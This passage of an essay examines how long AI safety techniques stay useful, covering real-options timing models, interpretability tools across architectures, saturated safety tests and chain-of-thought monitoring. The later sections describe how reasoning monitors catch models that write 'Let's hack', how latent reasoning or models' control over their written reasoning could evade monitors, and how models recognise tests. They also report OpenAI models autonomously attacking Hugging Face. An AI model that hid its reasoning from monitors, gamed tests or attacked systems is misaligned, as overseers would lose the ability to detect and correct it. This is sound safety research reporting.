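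Spending a little early can therefore be worthwhile even if the whole project looks like a loss. Pindyck mentions an earlier study that concluded that learning about costs could justify building demonstration plants for synthetic fuels.

A pilot helps only if it shows whether the technique works. Otherwise, the team has just built the tool more slowly. If the architecture is certain to survive, the expected value falls from 2.6 to 1.4 when the pilot is uninformative, which is worse than building straight away. A pilot on a small model may be uninformative if the technique could behave differently on a large one.

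The person who decides whether to continue must also be able to judge the result. According to work by Jeffrey MacKie-Mason that Pindyck cites, people abandon too many projects when the managers know more about the costs than the investors do. A safety funder who pays in stages should therefore agree with the team beforehand on what the pilot will measure and which result would justify the next payment.

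### Long lead times

Suppose another tool has the same cost and benefit as the original one but takes 12 months to build instead of three. The architecture again has a 60% chance of surviving until month 18, and the team again learns in month 3 whether it will. If the team starts now, the tool is in use for six months. If it waits for the news, the tool is in use for only three, so the benefit falls by half, from 10 to 5. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (5 − 4) = 0.6, compared with 2.4 for the tool that takes three months. A given delay takes away a larger share of a tool's useful life when the tool takes longer to build.

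The team can also stop a slow project early. If it spends the money evenly over the 12 months, it will have spent only 1 when the news arrives after three months, and it can abandon the work if developers have dropped the architecture. Starting now is therefore worth 0.6 × (10 − 4) − 0.4 × 1 = 3.2. The first three months serve as a pilot that doesn't delay the rest of the work.

Research on physical investment partly supports this. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modelled an electric utility that must meet growing but unpredictable demand. If a power plant takes one year to build, more uncertainty about demand leads the utility to invest later, as the standard theory predicts. If it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect on the timing, and can even lead the utility to invest slightly earlier. A utility that orders a plant only after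 demand rises will have a shortage until the plant opens, and that shortage costs much more if construction takes eight years.

Bar-Ilan and William Strange had reached a similar result about timing in 1996. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) reworked their model and found that, with a long enough lag, some uncertainty encourages investment but a lot discourages it. *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013) found that longer lags normally raise the return firms demand before they invest, and lower it only if the project is reversible enough or its value is growing fast enough.

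A long lead time is therefore not always a reason to start early. The case for starting early is strongest if the team can stop partway and reuse its work, and if a late tool would miss much of the harm it could have prevented. Safety projects take months rather than eight years, but the conditions they are meant for also change faster than electricity demand.

### When rivals are racing

*Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) showed that when investing first brings an advantage, the threat that a rival might do so reduces the option value of waiting and may eliminate it.

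Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at all cognitive tasks. Two developers each decide when to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each developer D, whichever of them deployed it. If the AGI is safe, the developer that deployed second gets a share S of its value, which may be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

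leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect a developer's choice between leading and following. Leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S) × π). But the leader expects a gain only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D)/((1 − S) × π). Between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", developers deploy even though they expect a loss.

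For example, if I = 1, D = 10, π = 50% and S = 0, each developer prefers leading to following once V exceeds 2, but the leader expects a gain only once V exceeds 12. If V is 6, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower expects to lose 5, so each would rather lead, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed. A worse catastrophe widens the range of V in which developers would rather lead at an expected loss than follow. If D doubles to 20, that range grows from 2–12 to 2–22.

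Developers that consider themselves safer than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a developer in this example puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 50% and its rival's at 40%, it prefers to deploy first no matter how little the AGI is worth.

These results depend on the assumption that if one developer holds back, the other deploys at once, with the same risk. If holding back might persuade the rival to do the same, or give it time for more safety research, D no longer cancels out and a greater danger does encourage caution. Tan contrasts the model with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to race and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's model explains why competitors might ignore the option to wait, but it compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment. Tan leaves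 it to later research to calculate what that option is worth.

Tan proposes either penalizing the leader for unsafe deployment or guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. In the example, if the follower received about 45% of the prize, developers would wait as long as is best for the two of them together. A penalty on the leader would have to be twice D to have the same effect. Tan accepts that no developer could pay that if D is the loss from global ruin, but a smaller penalty would still delay deployment somewhat.

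A race brings forward the need date for a safety team inside one of these companies. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe outcome rises with the time spent on safety research, with diminishing returns. If a given amount of time would give a 75% chance, half as much time would give 50%. Doubling the speed of safety research would bring the chance back to 75%, so techniques that speed up other safety work are especially valuable in a race.

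When one safety team builds a tool and publishes it, every other team can use it, so safety teams are not in the same kind of race with one another. But each team may wait for another to build the tool, which then arrives late or not at all. Funders can reduce this risk by agreeing on who will build what.

### Does the theory fit safety?

A firm can often check its estimate of a factory's value against market prices, but the benefit of a safety technique is the harm it prevents, which has no market price. Suppose a tool lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point. Its expected benefit is $10 million, but that figure is only as accurate as the team's estimate of that reduction.

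The lack of a market price also affects the formula. Pindyck derives it by assuming that investors can trade an asset whose price moves exactly with the project's value. Without such an asset, the same mathematics works with a discount rate in place of the interest rate, but no theory determines what that discount rate should be. McDonald and Siegel accept a similar limitation for the Everglades canal. The government can't sell the canal's future benefits, so V is the analysts' best guess of the gain in social welfare.

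The discount rate matters much less for short-lived techniques. At 20% volatility and a 4% cost of delay, increasing the rate from 4% to 10% raises the required ratio from 2 to 3.2. At a 50% cost of delay, the same increase raises it only from 1.04 to 1.05.

Estimating what it is worth to keep the choice open is harder without reliable probabilities. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) note that researchers can estimate the risk of a disease from many past cases, but can never observe enough cases of global climate change to do the same. A catastrophe caused by AI would be just as hard to predict this way. A team can still work out how far its estimates would have to change before it chose a different plan, as with the 50% and 75% limits for the safety tool. If the plausible estimates fall on both sides of a limit, a pilot is often a reasonable compromise, because its expected value is rarely far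 below that of the best plan. In the table of survival chances, the difference is never more than 0.2.

The theory can mislead a safety team that considers only the money. In the Everglades, construction is permanent, so the government keeps its options open by waiting. A safety team can't recover what it spends on a tool either, but the harm from a dangerous model may also be permanent, and the tool's cost may be small by comparison. If the team waits and the developer releases the model anyway, the team has kept its money but lost the chance to prevent the harm. In that case, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports building the tool early or delaying the release.

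The date a tool is needed also limits how long a team can wait for news. If the original safety tool had to be ready for a release in month 5, a team that waited until month 3 would finish a month late, unless the developer agreed to delay the release.

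## How long do safety techniques last?

A team deciding whether to build a tool, wait or start with a pilot needs some idea of how long the tool will stay useful. Nobody appears to keep a systematic record of when people adopted and abandoned safety techniques. The evidence consists of experiments on small models, a few public decisions by research teams, and the documents that companies publish with new models.

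### What changes, and how often

The things a technique depends on change at very different rates.

In 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, a paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues established reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a way to train neural networks. Developers still use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, lists RLHF among the methods used to train it. Reasoning models are newer than RLHF, and OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024.

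Individual models stay at the frontier for a much shorter time. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model so far. It then published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The company's best model therefore changed every two to three months, though customers can keep using older models.

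| What a technique may depend on | Example | Start | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The transformer | 2017 | Nine years, still in use |
| Training method | RLHF | 2017 | More than eight years, in use in February 2026 |
| Way of reasoning | Reasoning models | September 2024 | Two years, still in use |
| Model generation | Anthropic's most capable model | February 2026 | Two to three months before the next one |
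| A single tool | SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | August 2024 | 18 months before OpenAI gave it up |

One technique can depend on several of these things. A detector trained on one model's activations may be useless on the next model, two months later. But the method for making the detector may need only activations and labelled examples, which are available for any neural network. Monitoring a model's chain of thought falls between the detector and the method, since it needs models that reason in readable text.

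A team that says its technique will last a year should specify whether it means the method for building a tool or the tool itself. If a new model comes out every two months and the tool must be remade for each one, remaking it is a nuisance when it takes a day, but when it takes six weeks, the tool will be missing for much of each model's time at the frontier.

### Does a new architecture break interpretability tools?

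Interpretability research studies the numbers inside a model to find out how it works. It seems more vulnerable to changes in architecture than most safety work, because a new architecture may arrange those numbers differently.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three interpretability methods on recurrent neural networks, or RNNs. A transformer can look back at every earlier word in a text, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. An RNN reads in order and compresses everything so far into a fixed-size memory called its state. The RNNs tested were Mamba and RWKV, two recent designs that performed about as well as transformers of the same size.

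Their first test was of steering. Researchers collect pairs of answers that differ in one behaviour, such as whether the model agrees to being changed, and record the model's activations for each answer. They then calculate:

steering vector = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

Adding this vector to the activations while the model is running should make the behaviour more common, and subtracting it should make it rarer. Paulo and colleagues tried this for seven behaviours in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM. It had almost no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model, so Mamba's architecture can't be the only reason for the weak results. Among larger models, steering affected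 some behaviours less in RWKV than in the transformer Llama 2, but more consistently.

The "tuned lens" shows which next word a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It worked on both recurrent designs, and the predictions improved with depth, as they do in transformers. Paulo and colleagues had expected this, because the lens relies on each layer adding its result to a running total, and the recurrent networks do this too.

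For the last test, they trained models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They then trained linear probes to find the right answer in the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained the probes only on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, but the probes could still pick out the right answers to hard questions with "Bob", where the model's own output was wrong. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Probes on the transformer gave similar results.

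So the methods carried over, although each model needed its own steering vectors, lenses and probes. The tests came out in April 2024, only four months after Mamba itself. A team that had spent 2023 improving linear probes would have lost little if AI developers had switched to Mamba.

More recent studies have tried to adapt a more elaborate tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A language model represents more concepts than it has activations at any one point, so each activation helps to represent many concepts at once. An SAE is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts the activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the list. In one common version, training minimises:

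loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

A larger λ makes the SAE use fewer features at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept a person can recognise.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and Joshi (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, trained SAEs on a Mamba model and on Pythia, a transformer, and compared the features over 10 million tokens of text. Pythia had separate features for different formatting oddities, while in Mamba, unrelated oddities shared what the researchers call "junk drawer" neurons. They attribute this to Mamba's fixed-size state. A feature that responds to several unrelated things would be poor at detecting any one of them, so SAEs may be less useful on this kind of model. But the Mamba model had 130 million parameters and Pythia had 70 million, so architecture wasn't the only difference,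 and both are tiny by today's standards.

Another approach is to redesign the tool for the new architecture. *WriteSAE* (2026) presents an SAE for a recurrent network's state, which has no direct equivalent in a transformer.

Diffusion language models need different changes. They start with hidden or scrambled text and fill in many positions at once over several steps, rather than writing one word after another. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes how to train SAEs on these models, which involves choosing whether to learn from masked or unmasked positions. It steers the model by adding a feature's direction to the activations at every step, either throughout the text or only at the positions the model is about to fill in. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) also develops steering methods specifically for these models.

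These studies suggest that simple methods carry over almost unchanged, while more elaborate ones need some redesign. But the evidence is thin. Paulo and colleagues tested models of at most about 7 billion parameters and left out a hybrid model that combined recurrent layers with attention, the mechanism transformers use to draw on earlier parts of the input. A method that carries over may also still be too weak to rely on. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 ranks a wrong answer above a right one up to 30% of the time.

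### The sparse autoencoder and the linear probe

SAEs also show that a technique can lose much of its value without any change in architecture. Researchers began applying SAEs to language models in 2023, and SAEs soon became one of the most popular subjects in interpretability. By early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had studied them extensively but still didn't know how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE's features against.

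In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results of a practical test of SAEs. They used them to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The model was Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous-sounding text.

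The team expected SAEs to do best on these unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The baseline was an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations.

The linear probe was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

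To find out why, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations as rebuilt by the SAEs. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs had lost some information relevant to the task. Smith and colleagues also considered other explanations, including that "harmful intent" might depend on so many concepts that even a perfect SAE couldn't capture it in a few features.

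The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. One SAE feature that separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. A linear probe might have learned the same false clue if the team hadn't removed it.

Smith and colleagues wouldn't have changed direction because of this result alone. But other teams had found that SAEs did no better than simpler methods at steering models or removing knowledge from them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that simple baselines could do about as well as SAEs at spotting false clues in data. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, promising results for SAEs in that project repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. DeepMind's team gave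 less priority to basic research on SAEs, kept them as one tool among many, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

Linear probes, which outperformed SAEs, are older than SAEs. Researchers were using them on image classifiers by 2016, so waiting for a method that needed fewer resources would not have helped by itself. An early pilot comparing SAEs with linear probes would have taken few resources and might have redirected much of the work.

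Later evidence on SAEs is mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs recovered only 9% of the features the researchers had built into artificial data. Real activations may differ from artificial ones, but the result makes it harder to believe that SAEs find a model's own concepts. But *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering.

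Anthropic has also kept using SAEs. Nearly a year after DeepMind's decision, it examined SAE features to investigate specific behaviours in the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. The two companies' choices are compatible. A linear probe can find only what it was trained to find, using labelled examples of harmful requests, for instance. An SAE needs no labels, so it may reveal something that nobody thought to look for. The case for using SAEs to detect known problems lasted only about two years, but they are still used to explore unknown ones.

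### How quickly do tests wear out?

A test saturates when new models all get nearly full marks, so their scores no longer show which is better. This has happened to many safety tests in the last two years. OpenAI wrote in GPT-5's 2025 system card that its standard test for disallowed content no longer usefully measured small changes in safety. For GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI reported results on a harder set based on difficult conversations with real users.

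Anthropic had the same problem with Opus 4.6. The model responded safely to 99.64% of the harmful requests in the standard test, a set of 6,000 hand-written prompts, and its predecessor to 99.69%. Anthropic therefore generated a harder version, with 70,000 harmful requests that disguised their purpose and 70,000 harmless ones with suspiciously elaborate justifications.

Opus 4.6 responded safely to 99.18% of the harder harmful requests, so the harmful half of the new test was nearly saturated the first time Anthropic reported it. The harmless half still showed a difference between some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the previous autumn, wrongly refused 8.5% of the requests, while Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04%, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

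A perfect score on a refusal test is reassuring, at least about the requests in the test, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring when the score is low. When a model scores highly on a dangerous capability test, the developer can no longer use the test to rule out danger and has to find other evidence, just as the risk may be increasing.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's cybersecurity tests, so they could no longer track progress. In September, Anthropic assessed Fable 5.1 using other tests, including ExploitBench. The same month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

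Opus 4.6 had also roughly reached the score thresholds below which Anthropic could easily rule out that a model could do a junior researcher's job. The company relied mainly on staff opinion instead. None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could fully replace such a researcher, though some thought it might with much better supporting software. A survey like this is harder to repeat and compare than a test score, and its respondents work for the company that wants to release the model.

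A saturated test sometimes leaves a question unanswered. Anthropic measured how well a version of Fable 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range it associates with a higher level of risk, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

A saturated test can still show when a later model does worse. In Anthropic's standard tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. So a refusal test may stop measuring progress after a year but still catch regressions for several more. Keeping it takes little work, since the prompts already exist.

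But passing a test is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and should be considered alongside signs that the model can recognise tests.

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, shows in more detail how a test becomes less useful over time. Models try to fix real problems in public software projects, and automatic checks test their code. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as an improved version of an earlier benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped review the problems, and three people checked each one.

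SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were limiting the scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because one of its models couldn't solve them consistently. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem, for example, could be solved only by giving a function a particular name that the instructions never mentioned.

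That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole test. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, barely above what the best models had already reached. The faults were there from the beginning, but they matter much less when the best model scores 30% than when it scores 80%.

Some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible, apparently because their training data had included the answers. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce details of certain problems or solutions from memory. Scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had already seen, so OpenAI stopped reporting them and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

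This replacement became obsolete even faster. Frontier models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the test. OpenAI noted that AI agents now make such faults much easier to find, so an audit that once needed a large team of engineers can be done earlier in a test's use.

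Safety tests share some of these weaknesses. Developers can keep their own safety prompts private, which makes it less likely that models will see the answers in training. However, checking whether a response is safe may be harder than checking whether a program runs, so faulty grading could be just as common. A team designing a test of a fast-improving ability should probably plan for the test to measure progress for about a year, or less if models score high from the start.

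### Why short lives are easier to notice

Most of these examples are techniques or tests that people gave up, so they may make safety techniques seem shorter-lived than they are. When a team drops a technique, it often explains why. DeepMind's team published a long post about SAEs, and OpenAI published two audits of coding tests. Techniques that keep working attract less attention. For example, RLHF gets one sentence in the Opus 4.6 system card, which is more than 200 pages long.

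Steering has also become part of routine practice. Researchers introduced its modern form in 2023. In the Opus 4.6 assessment, Anthropic used it to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, then checked whether the model behaved worse. By September, the assessment of Fable 5.1 included an analysis of the model's internals to help judge how far to trust the other results. Someone who follows only announcements of new and abandoned methods could easily miss this kind of continued use.

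Even a complete list of abandoned techniques would give too low an average lifespan, because it leaves out techniques still in use. Suppose four techniques came into use three years ago, and two failed after a year while two still work. The failed ones lasted one year on average, but the average for all four is already two years and still rising. Interpretability and the testing of language models are young fields, so most of their techniques are too new to have lasted ten years.

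Other biases make techniques look more durable than they are. RLHF comes to mind as a lasting technique only because it survived, while few people remember the training methods from 2017 that led nowhere. Teams may also drop a tool without telling anyone, especially inside companies. Researchers who test whether methods carry over to a new architecture tend to choose well-known methods they expect to work.

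These cases are too few to give a reliable average lifespan, but they suggest why techniques become obsolete. SAEs lost ground to a simpler method, and the tests stopped being useful because models became more capable, learned the answers or exposed faults in the tests. The transformer remained the standard architecture throughout, so better models and better alternatives probably threaten a year-long project more often than a new architecture does.

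That could change if developers replaced the transformer, because many tools might then fail at the same time. The recurrent and diffusion studies suggest that researchers could quickly rebuild some of them on small models, but nobody has had to do it for a frontier model with a release date approaching.

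## Can a technique's useful life be extended?

Sparse autoencoders lost ground to a simpler method, and coding tests became less useful as models improved. The researchers who built them could do little about either. Developers have more control over how long they can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because their design and training decisions can shorten or extend that time.

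### Why written reasoning is worth reading

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or ask a person to check it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) reports that misbehaving models often write down what they are doing, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

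The technique works because of a limit in the transformer. A transformer passes each token, a word or part of a word, up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can draw on earlier ones, but information only moves up the stack. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes part of its input. If a model had 100 layers and each could do one step of a calculation, a calculation with 1,000 successive steps would have to pass through the text at least nine times.

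That text is usually readable because models learn during pre-training to use language much as people do, though nothing in the architecture requires it to be. Developers have also mostly rewarded reasoning models for correct answers without grading the reasoning, so training has put little direct pressure on the reasoning to look harmless.

On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to, but a developer can't count on this. Monitoring is therefore most reliable if the worst harms require long reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues think is likely for many of them but not all. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) uses this idea in a two-part safety argument. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, then that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning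 it does write out.

The technique has already proved useful, after several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the think tank AI Policy Network said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*).

### What could end it

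Korbak and colleagues named four developments that could make chains of thought harder to monitor.

More reinforcement learning is one change that could make a model's reasoning harder to read. Earlier chatbots learned almost entirely from text that people had written or rated. Reasoning models learn more from rewards for correct answers, which they get whether or not anyone can follow their reasoning. In earlier experiments, language models trained on such rewards sometimes drifted away from readable English.

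Developers could also train the chain of thought directly, for example by rewarding reasoning that is shorter or contains nothing offensive. The reasoning might then look better but reveal less about how the model reaches its decisions.

Training can have a similar effect indirectly. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may change its reasoning too.

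Finally, developers could adopt an architecture that uses latent reasoning, which means reasoning in internal states instead of words. Such a model feeds numbers, sometimes called "neuralese", from its upper layers straight back into lower ones, so a long calculation no longer has to pass through text.

Only the last of these requires a new architecture, since routine training decisions can cause the other three in an ordinary transformer. Schulz adds that reasoning models may not stay dominant for long, since the chatbots before them led the field only from November 2022 to December 2024. Work on this kind of monitoring would become irrelevant if a very different paradigm replaced reasoning models before AI became dangerous enough to need it.

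### Do frontier models still reason in words?

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed developments through October 2026 and found no confirmed case of a developer releasing a frontier model that reasons mainly in latent form.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caused the most concern of any model. Two days before its release in September, The Information reported that it was a "looped transformer", which runs each token through some of the same layers more than once. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

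OpenAI has not confirmed the looping. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks Astra probably uses some looping, but points out that twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well. He also notes that looped models can still write out their reasoning, and Astra does. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra's thinking had not moved to a hidden layer. Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI said was unintentional.

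OpenAI nevertheless reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, mostly because Astra's chains of thought are shorter and less informative. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the difference disappeared, though not in every test.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, meaning it solves half of the problems that would take a person that long, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the figures are roughly right, the model now needs to write out its reasoning for far fewer tasks. Another increase by the same factor would raise the horizon to more than four hours.

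An earlier reassuring result was also short-lived, although the test that produced it still worked. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of how well models follow instructions about the form of their own reasoning. A low score is reassuring because it suggests the model can't easily shape what a monitor reads. Six months later, in September, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time on chains of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

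OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause this by grading Astra's reasoning directly, and quite confident that changes in architecture weren't responsible. That leaves more gradual causes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. It also found that models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better after pre-training (lower perplexity), and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

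In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong user draganover gathered further evidence on perplexity and asked every frontier developer to publish how perplexity relates to monitorability in its own models. If the relationship holds generally, developers will find this cause especially hard to avoid, because lowering perplexity is a central aim of pre-training.

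### Can anyone monitor latent reasoning?

A move to latent reasoning would remove the written reasoning, but a monitor could still examine the model's activations. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how much of the ability to monitor this would recover, using versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters. One version wrote out its reasoning, while two others, trained with methods called CODI and SIM-CoT, replaced the written steps with a few internal states.

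The models answered school mathematics problems and common-sense questions, with and without a hint that gave the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is 1020". Ferreira and colleagues counted a model as relying on the hint if it answered correctly only when the hint was there. A monitor that saw only the hinted version had to detect this reliance. Some of the models hardly used the hints at first, so the researchers trained all the models to use them.

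They compared two main kinds of monitor. One was a language model trained to read the reasoning and the answer. For the latent models, it read a rough translation of the internal states into words. The other was a probe trained on the monitored model's activations as it answered. The table shows each monitor's approximate AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first figure is for questions like those in training, and the second is for a different set.

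| How the model reasons | Mathematics, text monitor | Mathematics, probe | Common sense, text monitor | Common sense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.68, 0.64 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.77, 0.63 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.77, 0.57 | 0.78, 0.53 |

Latent reasoning was therefore harder to monitor only in some cases. In mathematics, probes did almost as well on the latent models as on the one that wrote out its reasoning. On familiar common-sense questions, the probe did better on CODI than on the model with written reasoning. But monitors of the latent models became much less accurate on unfamiliar common-sense questions, where the probe on SIM-CoT did little better than guessing.

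The type of task mattered more than whether the reasoning was written. When the writing model relied on a hint in mathematics, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it didn't rely on one. Common-sense reasoning is looser, so the model could usually write a plausible argument for the hinted answer, which left a monitor less to notice.

These results make latent reasoning look less disastrous for monitoring, but they come from one small model and a behaviour that shows up in a single answer. Written reasoning matters most for long, difficult tasks, such as planning a cyberattack, but the experiment included no such tasks. Ferreira and colleagues also didn't test looped models, or whether probes would keep working after heavy reinforcement learning.

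### What developers can do to prolong it

Developers partly choose when chain-of-thought monitoring becomes obsolete, although they may make that choice without noticing. Korbak and colleagues advise them to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer could release an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training, or reject a new architecture that would make the reasoning unreadable. Schulz notes that governments could also discourage architectures that are harder to make safe.

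One company alone might achieve little. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further with such architectures even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Developers also have commercial reasons to abandon readable reasoning. Kahn reports that looping can make a model cheaper to run, and that hiding part of a model's reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on that reasoning.

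Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring depends on five conditions, and they propose that developers disclose more by reporting one thing for each.

| Condition | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | Access to the raw reasoning for qualified outsiders, with relevant details of the architecture |
| People can read the reasoning | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
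| It reflects how the model actually reached its answer | Scores on several kinds of test, before and after post-training |
| A monitor can use it to catch harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| It adds something to watching the model's actions | How much better monitors do with the reasoning than without it |

If an early condition fails, meeting the later ones doesn't help. For example, readable text is no use to a monitor if the text has no connection to the model's decisions. The last condition also tests whether the technique is still worth preserving, because developers can stop protecting a model's chain of thought if monitors that see only its actions become just as good.

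Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish. No company covers all five proposed figures, but at least one has reported on each, so the proposal seems practical. Publishing the figures would let companies see whether their competitors are also making trade-offs to preserve monitorability. However, most current figures come from the companies' own tests, which differ too much to compare easily.

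Disclosure has not been enough so far. OpenAI reported Astra's decline and drew a lot of criticism, but released the model anyway. It justified the release by citing tests in which Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol did. That argument is reasonable if the tests are sound, but Astra often recognises when it is being tested.

A commitment would go further than disclosure. OpenAI wrote that it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not define the limit in Astra's system card, and until it does, nobody outside the company can tell whether a future model has crossed it.

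Developers can also invest in finding out what causes the decline. OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning in later training runs. If it can, the technique may last for several more generations of models.

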